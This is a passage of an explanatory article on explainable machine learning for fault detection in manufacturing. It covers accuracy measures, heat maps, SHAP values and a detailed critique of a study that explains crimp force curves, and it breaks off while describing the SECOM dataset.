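# Explainable machine learning for fault detection and quality control in manufacturing

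## How machine learning judges quality on a production line, and what it means to explain a verdict

Manufacturers inspect products during production and at the end of the line to check that they meet their specification, the written requirements for dimensions, strength, appearance or function. Factories now do part of this quality inspection with machine learning, in which a computer program learns its rule for passing or rejecting a part from past examples. The result is often a black-box model, meaning that people cannot readily follow how it gets from input to verdict. Explainable machine learning, also called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), is the collection of methods that try to make such verdicts understandable.

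A fault is a departure from the specified state of a product or process, and a fault in a product is also called a defect. For example, a worn press tool is a fault in the process, and a cracked housing that comes out of the press is a defect. An inspection error is either an escape, in which a defective product is passed as good, or a false reject, in which a good product is rejected as defective.

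### What the inspection looks at

The most familiar data are images. People are not ideally suited to visual inspection, because the human eye copes well with variety and inspection means looking at the same product over and over. Two inspectors also often disagree. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes image data from two manufacturers that show how narrow the tasks can be. At a Philips plant in the Netherlands, the model had to tell a properly printed shaver logo from one with a double or interrupted print. At Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of plastic components, it had to check whether the small links and slats of a car's air vent were present and correctly assembled.

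NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes such cameras at Roper Corp., a GE Appliances plant in Georgia that makes cooking appliances. If a camera detects an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music until someone comes. The company's vice president of manufacturing says halting one assembly line costs 300 to 500 dollars a minute. False alarms are therefore expensive too, even though customers never see them.

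Cameras only capture a product's surface. When quality depends on structure or chemistry, the factory has to test the product in a laboratory or rely on signals from the process, according to *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022). Some of these signals are curves, such as the force on a press over one stroke or the temperature of an oven over one cycle. Others form tables, with a row for each product and a column for each machine setting or sensor reading. Heider and colleagues studied REHAU, a company that makes plastic edge bands, the strips that cover the cut edges of boards. The machine melts plastic granules and pushes the melt through a shaped opening, and if the pressure is right, the dimensions will be too. The pressure depends on eight adjustable settings, but the relationship is far from proportional, and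 operators have traditionally tuned the settings from experience. Sound can also be used, as in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (2026), which pairs images of castings and metal surfaces with recordings of running machines.

### From fixed limits to learned models

The simplest automatic inspection uses a fixed limit. An engineer might set the machine to reject any joint whose peak force stayed below 800 newtons. Statistical process control, the classical discipline of monitoring production, refines this idea with control charts. An engineer plots a measurement over time, draws limits around its mean, commonly at three standard deviations, and investigates any point outside them. Neither method needs a separate explanation, because the measurement and the limit already give the reason for the alarm. If a joint is rejected at 780 newtons, the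 reason is that the force was below 800.

*Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control* (Qiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews where classical control charts break down. These charts assume that readings are independent and normally distributed. Sensors that record many times a second violate the independence assumption because each reading resembles the last. Tool wear also shifts the process over time, and standard charts respond poorly to small shifts. Charting many variables at once makes false alarms common. With limits at three standard deviations, a normally distributed reading from a healthy process falls outside them about 0.27% of the time. If a plant charts 300 such readings, all independent, the chance of at least one false signal at any given moment is about 56%.

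A learned model takes many inputs at once and can respond to combinations of them. For example, a moulded part may be sound at high pressure or at low temperature but defective when both occur together, which separate limits on pressure and temperature cannot express. The two main ways to train such a model are supervised learning and anomaly detection. In supervised learning, engineers train the model on products that people have already labelled good or defective. In anomaly detection, the model learns what good products look like and flags deviations, so it does not need examples of every defect. One common design for anomaly detection is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on good products reconstructs them well, so a large reconstruction error indicates something unfamiliar. Rožanec and colleagues note that supervised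 models usually perform best but need labelled examples, which are expensive to collect. Examples of defects matter most, but they are also the scarcest because production is designed to avoid defects.

A machine learning system still uses a fixed limit, but applies it at the end of the calculation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a 2026 study of how people understand explanations, includes a typical case in which a model gives each printed circuit board a quality score from 0 to 100, and any board below 90 is rejected. Somebody chose that limit, and raising it to 95 would let fewer defective boards through but reject more good ones.

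### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is usually the first number people ask for, but it can be close to useless in a factory. If 1% of 10,000 parts are defective, a model that catches 95% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones is 95% accurate, while a model that passes every part is 99% accurate and catches no defects.

| | Model rejects | Model passes |
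|---|---|---|
| 100 defective parts | 95 catches | 5 escapes |
| 9,900 good parts | 495 false rejects | 9,405 correct passes |

The model judges 9,500 of 10,000 parts correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. A program that passes every part without inspecting it is correct on 9,900, an accuracy of 99%, but it catches no defects. Two other measures reflect this difference. The defect detection rate, the share of defective parts caught, is 95% for the model and zero for the program. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective parts caught and the share of good parts passed, is 95% for the model and 50% for the program.

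Even balanced accuracy leaves out the share of alarms that are false, which workers on the factory floor notice at once. The model raised 590 alarms, and 495 of them (about 84%) were false, partly because defects are rare. If 10% of the parts were defective, the same model with the same two error rates would catch 950 defective parts and falsely reject 450 good ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be false.

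Public data are similarly lopsided. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) use a collection of wafer maps, which are diagrams showing which chips on a silicon disc failed their electrical test. People have labelled 172,950 of the maps, and roughly 85% of these show no defect pattern. A model that always answered "no pattern" would therefore be about 85% accurate, so Jia and colleagues judge their models by balanced accuracy and a related measure that gives every class of defect equal weight.

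A plant with 590 alarms and 95 real defects needs someone to check the alarms, or it will scrap many good parts. Rožanec and colleagues propose that the system settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a human inspector, along with an image that hints at where the defect may be. That hint is an explanation, and its quality matters because the inspector may follow it. Overreliance occurs when the inspector accepts a wrong hint even though an unaided look would have shown the error.

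### Explanations computed after training

Some models need no added explanation because people can read them. Heider and colleagues favour models made of if-then rules for this reason, but concede that long lists of rules or complicated conditions soon become hard to follow. Black-box models are usually given a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes from the trained model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find some irony in using a second complicated piece of software to explain an opaque one. Because the explanation is computed separately, it can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Explanations may be global, describing how the model behaves overall, or local, describing one verdict, which is what an inspector wants when examining a rejected part.

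For images, the standard local explanation is a heat map, an overlay that colours the areas that weighed most in the model's verdict. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, uses the later layers of an image network, which turn the picture into a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the score for "defective" is to each grid, adds up the grids weighted by those sensitivities, and stretches the sum over the original picture. The map can be no finer than the grids. In one network that Jia and colleagues tested, the last grid was only two cells by two, for an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

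RISE, another method, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It covers random parts of the picture many times, records the model's score each time, and averages the masks, weighted by their scores. Areas appear bright in the resulting map if the score tends to be high when they are visible. RISE works with any model, but it has to run the model many times for each explanation.

Neither method diagnoses the defect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* presents a circuit-board heat map in which yellow marks the regions that strongly influenced the assessment, and warns that the map shows where the anomaly is but not why it arose or what type of defect it is.

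### SHAP values and a worked example

For curves and tables, the usual tool is feature attribution, which gives each input (a "feature") a number for how much it pushed the model's output up or down. The best-known version is the SHAP value, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived from the Shapley value of game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings fairly when the players contribute unequally and some of them play better together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this product and its average output.

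Write $v(S)$ for the output to expect from the model when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $F$ for the set of all features, the value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket on the right is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins a set of features that are already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly that set comes before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

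With two features, there are only two orders in which to add them. Suppose a model predicts that a moulded part is defective with probability 0.05 when it has neither feature, 0.25 when it has only A (say, the temperature), 0.15 when it has only B (the pressure), and 0.75 when it has both. If A comes first, it raises the probability by 0.20, from 0.05 to 0.25. If A comes second, it raises the probability by 0.60, from 0.15 to 0.75. The average, 0.40, is A's SHAP value. B adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.05 and 0.75.

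Feature A alone would raise the probability by 0.20, and B alone would raise it by 0.10. The remaining 0.40 of that 0.70 appears only when they occur together, and the formula splits it equally between them. A chart with one bar for each feature doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the combination.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties, including that the contributions add up to the output. Another is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, the feature's Shapley value does not fall. Calculating the values exactly requires every subset of features, about a million for 20 sensors, so software usually estimates them from samples. Martens and colleagues warn that the features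 identified as important can then differ between two runs with different random seeds.

The other difficulty is deciding what "not known" means. A model generally needs a value in every column, so the method has to fill in the unknown ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two main conventions. One replaces the unknown feature with values from a reference set, regardless of the known features. The other uses only values that tend to accompany the known ones. The two agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are on a production line. Suppose a pressure as high as this part's tends to come with a high temperature. Under the second convention, knowing B gives information about A, so the probability for B alone might rise from 0.15 to 0.35 while the other three figures barely change. A then gets about 0.30 and B about 0.40,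 which reverses their ranking although neither the model nor the part has changed. Different attribution methods disagree even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Faithful, plausible and actionable explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation describes what the model actually used, while a plausible one agrees with what experts expect, whether or not the model worked that way. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies equally to inspecting castings. Suppose a model rejects a casting and the heat map highlights a small pore. An experienced inspector finds this convincing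 because pores are a known defect, but the model may have responded to a shadow beside the pore. A map that highlights an empty corner of the picture looks like nonsense, but it may faithfully show that the model has learned to recognise the lighting at one camera station, which makes it more useful to whoever maintains the model.

Faithfulness is harder to judge than plausibility, which an expert can assess by looking, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, with researchers relying on indirect tests that each make their own assumptions. A common test for heat maps is deletion, in which the tester erases the highlighted pixels, brightest first, and watches how quickly the model's score drops. A fast drop suggests that the pixels mattered. Jia and colleagues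 ran this test on wafer maps. One pairing of model and explanation method scored 0.211 (lower is better), and three others scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the models reversed. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the erasing method. Most published work on industrial inspection, according to Jia and colleagues, includes no such test and shows only that the map highlights the right region, which is evidence of plausibility.

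An explanation is actionable if the reader can tell from it what to check, adjust or stop. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, give an example from monitoring worker fatigue, contrasting the statement that a variable X1 drives fatigue with the instruction to "lower the bench 85 cm to reduce overhead reaching". The first may be perfectly faithful, but it doesn't tell anyone what to change. In quality control, *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes beyond attribution. Its method varies one machine setting at a time while holding the others fixed, plots how the prediction changes, and uses the plot to recommend a range for that setting. The range's usefulness to staff depends on the model being right about the process and not just about past data.

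### What the operator, the process engineer and the auditor need

An auditor may need an explanation months after the part has shipped. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) lists complaints, audits and internal quality discussions as the occasions when a company must be able to say why it classed a component as defective. The auditor needs a record of the verdict, the limit in force at the time and the grounds for the decision. The auditor also has to know whether the system deserved trust in the first place, which heat maps for single parts do not show. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that safety certifiers want to see what steps a company took to verify and validate the system.

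The process engineer cares less about one part than about why Tuesday's parts were worse than Monday's. In the interviews at REHAU, Heider and colleagues found that process engineers wanted to understand the process and what had gone wrong. An engineer who knows the machine can compare SHAP values across hundreds of parts, notice that one setting often has one of the largest values, and test that setting. The test is necessary because SHAP values describe the model and do not establish what causes faults in the plant.

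Faubel et al. (2023), in *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications*, count operators, supervisors and maintenance staff as end users, separate from domain experts such as process engineers. In their example, operators at a pulp mill accept or reject recommended actions. An operator at a running machine needs a brief explanation of whether to believe the alarm, where to look and what to do next. The interviews at REHAU suggest that graphs and dashboards do not meet this need, though the evidence is modest because it comes from one company and some interviewees were speaking for colleagues or subordinates. Pereira and colleagues similarly conclude from a literature survey that SHAP and related methods make sense to data scientists but rarely give factory operators anything to act on.

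The moulding example shows why. A SHAP bar chart for the rejected part has a bar of 0.40 for temperature and one of 0.30 for pressure. The bars do not show whether the temperature was too high or too low, because a positive value only means that this temperature raised the predicted probability of a defect. They are also in units of probability, while the control panel is in degrees. If the temperature returned to its usual range and the pressure stayed the same, the model's estimate would be about 0.15, the figure for B alone, rather than the 0.35 an operator might get by subtracting the temperature bar. The operator has to work this out while the line is stopped. The chart is even harder to use when the inputs are points along a force curve, as on a press that crimps wires, because no dial on the machine corresponds to the 212th point of a curve.

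## Crimped wires: explaining a force curve to the operator

Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, studied crimping, which joins a wire to a metal terminal by pressure, without solder. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, they trained a model to recognise faulty crimps from the force on the press and computed SHAP values for its predictions. Operators cannot act on a single point of a force curve, so the researchers turned these values into a coloured band drawn along the curve. They tested the explanations by retraining the model on incomplete curves and by asking process experts.

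### Why nobody tests every crimp

A crimp terminal has two upright metal flanks. A worker or a machine strips the insulation from the end of a wire and lays the bare copper strands between the flanks. A press then drives down a shaped stamp, which bends the flanks over the strands and squeezes the metal into one joint. Car wiring and control cabinets depend on these joints to carry current and withstand pulling.

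Engineers mainly control the crimp height, which is the height of the joint after compression. According to IEEE, a joint that is too high makes poor electrical contact, and one that is too low may have severed strands and a weaker grip. An electrical test cannot find the right height by itself, because an over-compressed joint can conduct very well. *Building a Crimp Process You Can Trust*, from Wiring Harness News, reports that resistance keeps falling as compression rises, while the force needed to pull the wire out peaks and then declines because the press has begun to damage the strands.

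Measuring a crimp's pull-out force means pulling until the joint fails, and examining its inside means cutting it open. Hofmann, Regenhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based prediction of quality characteristics in joining processes*, point out that factories can do this only to samples, so they need indirect evidence for every crimp in between. Hofmann and colleagues predict crimp height and pull-out force from the force curve, in the best case to within 0.06% of the measured value.

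### How commercial monitors read the force

A sensor on the press records the force during each working stroke, and a control unit turns the signal into a curve of a few hundred points, as Assembly's *Crimp Force Monitoring* describes. Hofmann and colleagues use 500 points and divide them into four phases:

1. Centring (up to point 75): the stamp touches the flanks and lines them up.
2. Rolling-in (points 76 to 150): the stamp bends the flanks around the strands, and the force may rise slightly.
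3. Compression (points 151 to 345): the ends of the flanks reach the strands, the press deforms both, and the force climbs steeply.
4. Springback (points 346 to 500): the stamp has passed its lowest point, the joint springs back a little, and the force drops rapidly.

A commercial monitor compares each new curve with a reference curve from joints that engineers have verified by destructive testing. The system on the Erlangen press uses the area under the curve in three zones. If $F(d)$ is the force at point $d$, the area of zone $k$ is roughly

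$$A_k=\sum_{d\in\text{zone }k}F(d)$$

and the monitor rejects the crimp if any $A_k$ falls below a minimum or above a maximum that an engineer has set. Other makers use the peak force or the slope.

As with other fixed limits, the operator can see which of the three zones went out of range and, with enough experience, infer the cause. Dosch, who heads research and development at Schäfer, a German manufacturer of crimping presses, describes how this works in the company's monitor in *Monitoring Crimp Quality in Real Time*. Missing strands leave less copper to deform, which lowers both the peak force and the area. Insulation caught in the joint, he says, delays the rise in force and often makes the peak higher. The experts consulted in Erlangen, however, said that thick insulation can make the force rise earlier.

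The rule reduces 500 readings to three areas, so it misses faults that change the shape of the curve but hardly change the areas. Harmless variation in the material can also trigger an alarm. Engineers have to set the limits again for new products, which takes time and many test crimps. A model that learns from whole curves could avoid these problems, but the operator would no longer see which limit the crimp had broken.

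### Staged faults and a random forest

Hofmann and colleagues found no suitable public data, a shortage common across manufacturing, so they recorded their own. They made 1,617 crimps on a semi-automatic press with two sizes of copper wire, one with 16 strands and one with 12. Of these, 805 were good. For another 515, they stripped the wire correctly and then cut off one, two or three strands. For the remaining 297, they stripped 3 millimetres of the wire instead of 4, so the press caught some of the insulation. Both faults occur on automated lines, where a blade set too deep cuts strands and a wrong stop position feeds the wire in too far or not far enough.

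For each crimp, the team kept the 500 readings taken while the stamp was in contact with the terminal, shifted the curve to start at zero and rescaled it to a fixed range. The model, a random forest, received all 500 numbers, with no areas or slopes picked out by hand. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the force at point 212 is below a certain value, and the forest averages the trees' results. This forest had 150 trees with up to 20 tests in a chain. A person could follow one short tree, but not 150 long ones, so the forest counts as a black-box model.

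The forest had only three classes: good, missing strands and crimped insulation. If the stamp cracked, for example, the forest would still assign the resulting curve to one of the three, whereas a monitor that compares each curve with a reference flags any large deviation.

### 95.9% accuracy, and the monitor it would replace

The team trained the forest on 1,293 curves and tested it on the other 324, 161 from good crimps and 163 from defective ones. The forest made 13 mistakes: 6 false rejects, 4 escapes and 3 defects caught but assigned to the wrong type. (The paper counts a good crimp as the positive result, so its "false positives" are the escapes.) Accuracy was 95.9%, the defect detection rate was 97.5%, and balanced accuracy was about 97%.

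Half of the test crimps were defective, a far higher share than in a real plant. Suppose that one crimp in a thousand is defective and the error rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 crimps, the forest would catch about 98 of the 100 defective ones and reject about 3,700 good ones, so about 97 of every 100 alarms would be false. This estimate is rough because it rests on six false rejects, but at these rates the operator would usually need an explanation to recognise a false alarm.

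The same press also had a commercial monitor, and *A Dataset of Univariate Crimp Force Curves for Data-Driven Time Series Analysis* (Hofmann, Bründl and Franke, 2025) reports its results on an enlarged set of 2,439 curves. The monitor rejected none of the 1,628 good crimps but passed 200 of the 811 staged defects, a detection rate of about 75%, well below the forest's. However, 123 of those 200 crimps lacked only one strand, which is 6% of the thicker wire and 8% of the thinner one. Some industry standards allow up to 10% of the strands to be missing, so a plant working to such a standard could ship these crimps.

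The dataset paper extends this excuse to the 43 passed crimps with two missing strands, which is harder to accept because two strands are 12.5% of one wire and almost 17% of the other. For insulation, the standard requires monitors to react only when the plastic takes up more than 30% of the crimp length, and the team believes the 33 passed crimps with this fault stayed below that limit. Much of the forest's advantage therefore comes from catching crimps that the industry may accept, and it falsely rejects nearly 4% of good crimps, while the monitor rejected none. The figures also come from different samples, 324 curves for the forest and all 2,439 for the monitor.

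### From 500 SHAP values to four coloured phases

The usual SHAP bar chart does not help an operator understand such a curve. In Hofmann and colleagues' example, the nine most important points have values between 0.01 and 0.02, while the other 491 together account for 0.66, so no single point decides the prediction. Neighbouring points record almost the same force, so different trees can use different neighbours for the same purpose, which spreads the importance across all of them. An operator told that point 212 contributed 0.015 would not know what happened in the press at that moment or whether 0.015 is a lot.

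The team's answer was to explain the curve in segments that have a physical meaning. For each phase $i$, with its set of points $S_i$, they averaged the SHAP values $\phi_d$:

$$I_i=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{d\in S_i}\phi_d$$

They then rescaled the four averages to a colour gradient and drew a band in those colours around the force curve, with the predicted class above it. The strongest colour marks the phase that most influenced the prediction. This clearly improves on the bar chart because the operator sees the explanation on a familiar curve, divided into segments that match what the press does.

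Averaging can make a phase with strong effects in both directions look unimportant, though, because positive and negative SHAP values within the phase cancel. Rescaling always gives some phase the strongest colour, even when the forest's prediction was uncertain and no phase contributed much. The average also ignores the length of a phase, while the total contribution is the average multiplied by the number of points. For missing strands, the average over the test curves was 0.00196 in the rolling-in phase and 0.00168 in compression, which puts rolling-in first. But compression has 195 points and rolling-in only 75, so the totals are about 0.33 for compression and 0.15 for rolling-in, which reverses the ranking.

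The same arithmetic casts doubt on part of the published results. The SHAP values for a curve add up to the difference between the forest's output for that curve and the average output. About a third of the curves have missing strands, so the average output for that class should be near 0.32. If the outputs are probabilities, as they normally are for a random forest, the difference cannot exceed roughly 0.68. However, the averages published for crimps with two missing strands imply a difference of about 1.0. Hofmann and colleagues conclude from these averages that the compression phase matters more as more strands are missing, which is physically reasonable but not reliably supported by inconsistent figures.

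Another way to explain the curve in segments would be to treat each phase as one player in the SHAP calculation. With four phases there are only 16 subsets, so a computer could evaluate them all, and there would be no average to take. Someone would still have to choose what replaces an "unknown" phase.

### Retraining the model without a phase

To test whether the highlighted phases mattered, the team removed phases from all the curves and retrained the forest. For each of the 14 ways to remove one, two or three phases, they trained three new forests, one with the readings set to zero, one with them replaced by a random value and one with them deleted, for a total of 42.

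Retraining matters because the original forest was trained only on complete curves. If it failed on a curve with a hole in it, the cause could be the unfamiliar shape rather than the missing information. A forest trained on curves with the same hole can learn to ignore it. The table gives the accuracy on the test curves, with a range where the three versions differed.

| Phase | Accuracy without this phase | Accuracy with only this phase |
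|---|---|---|
| Centring | 94.8–95.4% | 76.9–79.6% |
| Rolling-in | 95.4% | 76.9–77.5% |
| Compression | 86.1% | 90.4–91.7% |
| Springback | 95.4% | 77.8–79.6% |

Only the loss of the compression phase clearly reduced accuracy. The other differences are tiny, and 95.4% instead of 95.9% means just two more errors among 324 curves. When the team trained the original model on five different portions of the training data, its accuracy ranged from 93.4% to 97.6%, so a difference of half a percentage point is well within the noise.

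Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the highlighted phases have a significant impact on the forest's decisions. This is right for the compression phase. No forest retrained without it scored above 86.1%, while the original forest scored 95.9%, so the original must have used that phase for a good share of its decisions.

However, the test cannot establish how much weight the original forest gave to each phase, because it measures what a new forest can learn from the remaining data. Removing springback alone barely changed accuracy, but removing it together with compression cut accuracy to about 80%, compared with 86.1% when only compression was removed. Springback therefore contains information about the faults, and compression contains most of the same information. The original forest could have relied on either phase, and the forest trained without springback would have scored the same.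 Likewise, the averages rank rolling-in first for missing strands, while retraining suggests it is dispensable. This could happen if the original forest used rolling-in and the retrained one found a substitute in the other phases.

The band shown to the operator also explains a single crimp, while the retraining figures summarize results for 324 crimps. A more direct check would keep the original forest, replace the highlighted phase of a rejected curve with the same phase from a good crimp, and see whether the forest still rejects the curve. This test would be imperfect because the splice would create an artificial jump in the curve, but it would at least examine the model that produced the explanation.

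The last column of the table shows that a forest that received only the centring phase classified at least 77% of the curves correctly, whereas always answering "good" would be right on about half. This is surprising because the stamp is only lining up the flanks at that stage, and the team's experts considered the phase irrelevant to both faults. Perhaps the early readings contain a real trace of the fault that the experts had not noticed. The rescaling may also be responsible, because if the team divided each curve by its own peak, as their description suggests, every early reading depends on the height of the peak. The recording procedure is another possible cause. Hofmann and colleagues report in the dataset paper that staff recorded the classes in separate batches, for example 50 good crimps and then 100 with crimped insulation. If the press or the handling changed slightly between batches,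 a forest could learn to recognise the batch, and a random split would put curves from the same batch in both training and test data. Testing on batches from a day not used in training would show whether this happened.

### Two experts and four phases

The second test was meant to check the coloured band. Two process experts, working independently, received a force curve labelled with its fault. They rated how clearly each phase indicated that fault, from 0 (no impact) to 3 (significant impact), and described what happens physically in the press. The researchers then compared the ratings with the model's output.

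| Phase | Missing strands: average SHAP value | Missing strands: expert ratings | Crimped insulation: average SHAP value | Crimped insulation: expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 0.0008 | 0 and 0 | 0.0004 | 0 and 0 |
| Rolling-in | 0.0020 | 0 and 1 | 0.0009 | 3 and 2 |
| Compression | 0.0017 | 3 and 3 | 0.0027 | 3 and 1 |
| Springback | 0.0003 | 0 and 0 | 0.0004 | 0 and 0 |

The table only partly supports Hofmann and colleagues' statement that the experts' assessment "confirms the model's findings". Centring and springback matter least in both the experts' ratings and the model's results. For missing strands, both experts rated compression far ahead, because fewer strands mean less total force, but rolling-in is slightly ahead in the model's averages. For crimped insulation, one expert rated rolling-in and compression equally and the other rated rolling-in higher, while the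 model gave compression three times the weight of rolling-in.

The claim of agreement rests mostly on two example pictures, one for each fault. In the picture for missing strands, compression does have the strongest colour. In the picture for crimped insulation, springback has the second strongest colour, although both experts had rated it 0.

The disagreement about insulation may come from where the researchers set the boundary between phases. In the dataset paper, curves with crimped insulation become noticeably steeper from about point 150, where rolling-in ends and compression begins. An expert may count the steeper rise as part of rolling-in, while the software assigns every point after 150 to compression. The researchers similarly note that the transition could belong to either phase, and they suggest that future work examine whether the boundaries should move with the data. But if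 moving a boundary can change whether the model agrees with the experts, neither agreement nor disagreement is strong evidence.

Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the explanations are plausible, because the experts judged the curves and not the forest, which might have relied on something different. They did not judge the band either, since the researchers made the comparison afterwards. There were also only two experts, and neither took part as an operator. Nobody had to decide whether an alarm was real, find a cause or correct a machine, so the claim that the method helps operators understand and act on its output remains untested. Trials with factory workers, where they exist, come closer to testing it.

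### What an operator could do with the band

Suppose an operator sees a rejected crimp labeled "missing strands", with a band that is darkest over the compression phase. The label alone is a reason to check whether the stripping blades are cutting too deep or the weight of the cable reel has pressed the wire out of round. "Crimped insulation" points to the blade settings and the stop position. If the monitor only reports good or bad, the operator has to work out what to check without a defect label. Dosch lists AI recognition of defect types among the features that Schäfer still plans to add.

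The band contributes much less. In both of the paper's example pictures, the strongest colour falls on compression, so it doesn't distinguish the two faults. Averaged over the test curves, rolling-in ranks first for missing strands and compression ranks first for crimped insulation. But the lead for missing strands is narrow and individual crimps vary widely, so the colour is an unreliable guide to which fault occurred. The band also doesn't show whether the force was too high or too low, which the commercial monitor does by drawing the new curve over the reference. An operator who suspects a false alarm would probably learn more from the reference curve than from the band, because a new curve that lies almost on top of the reference is a good reason to doubt the verdict. The same screen could show both.

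Later work by the same group moved back towards the monitor's method. In *PB-IAD*, Hofmann, Scheck and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, a general language model from OpenAI, only two numbers for each curve: the slope between points 150 and 190 and the area between points 250 and 300. The prompt also contained background on crimping, a process expert's rules in ordinary language, and the same two numbers for three good crimps. On 150 curves from the thicker wire, 100 of them from defective crimps, the model rejected no good crimps and caught 92% of the defects. Without the background and the expert's rules, it caught 76%.

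The model returned a verdict with a written reason. In one example, the crimp had an area of 29.2, compared with 31.2 to 32.4 for the three good crimps. Without the expert's rules, the model classed this difference as minor and passed the crimp. With them, it rejected the crimp and gave as the reason that the area, and therefore the force, was lower than in any of the references. From this the operator can learn in which part of the stroke the crimp deviated, in which direction and by how much, which the band does not show. The researchers do not intend the written reason as a diagnosis of the cause, and the result isn't directly comparable with the forest's 95.9%, since the sample was smaller and people had chosen the two features in advance. Still, two well-chosen features and a few written rules worked well on these faults, which weakens the case for a black-box model that then needs explaining.

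### Injection moulding, where some inputs are settings

Explanations are easier to use when the model's inputs include things an operator can change. At a German injection-moulding plant, researchers trained a random forest on two weeks of production data from 2022 to predict the weight of each plastic part. Weight is a convenient target because a part with the right weight very probably has the right dimensions too, and the plant can weigh every part quickly without destroying it, whereas measuring a crimp's pull-out force destroys the crimp.

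Five of the inputs were settings, including the melt temperature and the set pressure. The other six were measurements of the running process, such as the cycle time and the maximum pressure. SHAP values ranked cycle time first and melt temperature second. Because operators could not adjust the cycle time directly, the researchers used the SHAP values to choose two settings to examine more closely. They chose melt temperature because it ranked high overall, and set pressure because it contributed to the unusual weights of individual parts, although it ranked lower.

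That closer look turned the readings of each setting over time into 12 summary numbers, including the mean, the spread, the trend and the skewness (how lopsided the distribution of readings is). Adding these to the inputs cut the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.01025 to 0.00251. It also made the skewness of the set pressure the most important input and sharply reduced the importance of cycle time, although the plant and the parts were the same. Cycle time had apparently been standing in for fluctuations that the first model's other inputs did not capture, and an engineer who had acted on the first ranking would have focused on the wrong variable.

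The resulting advice was for operators to keep melt temperature and set pressure steady and to step in before they drift. This is sensible and more specific than a coloured band, but the researchers did not test whether changing a setting improved the weights, and they left trials with operators for later work. Durnagöz et al. (2026) used explanations in a similar way for spot welding in car bodies. Their models used data from a running production line to predict expulsion, in which molten metal erupts from the weld, and the explanations helped experts look for the causes of individual cases. In both plants, the explanations went to people with time to study the process rather than to an operator at a stopped machine.

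## Public sensor data and the simulated chemical plant

Hofmann and colleagues recorded their own crimping data, but most researchers have no press and test their methods on a few public datasets. Testing a prediction requires only the inputs and a label for each product, while testing an explanation also requires knowing what the inputs mean and, ideally, what caused each fault. The two best-known sets of real factory data, SECOM and the Bosch production-line data, provide neither the meaning of the inputs nor the causes of the faults. The Tennessee Eastman process provides both, but its data come from a simulated chemical plant.

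### Why factories publish so little

Most production data contain few faults to learn from. *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches Towards Rare Event Analysis* (Shvalika, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper mill that recorded its sensor readings every two minutes for about a month. Of the 18,398 records, 124 marked a break in the paper sheet. Labels can also be expensive, because some tests, such as the pull-out test for crimps, destroy the product.

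Secrecy may be the larger obstacle. A plant's yield, the share of its products that pass inspection, shows how well the company has mastered the process, and the machine settings show how. Companies therefore keep such data private or remove whatever would identify the process. Golendukhina, Wiesmayr and Felderer, in *A Review of Publicly Available Datasets from Manufacturing Systems*, examined 52 datasets and found only nine that explained the variables, the process and how the data were collected. None of the nine came from Kaggle, where companies post data for prediction contests.

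The reviewers count four of the nine datasets as real, two as experimental and three as simulated or synthetic. Only two of the four real datasets come from factories, and both cover computer-controlled cutting machines. Of the other two, one contains temperature, humidity, light and voltage readings from a research laboratory in Berkeley, and one comes from a university test rig for flows of water, air and oil. The review excluded image collections and chemical production, so the full supply of public data is somewhat larger.

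### Columns without names

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SECOM* (2008) contains data on 1,567 production units from a semiconductor plant, each with 591 features and a pass or fail result from testing on the line. Of these units, 104 (6.6%) failed. The donors, McCann and Johnston, wanted researchers to rank the features by their effect on yield so that process engineers could find out why yield had dropped. But they published no description of the features, so a ranking can identify them only by column number.

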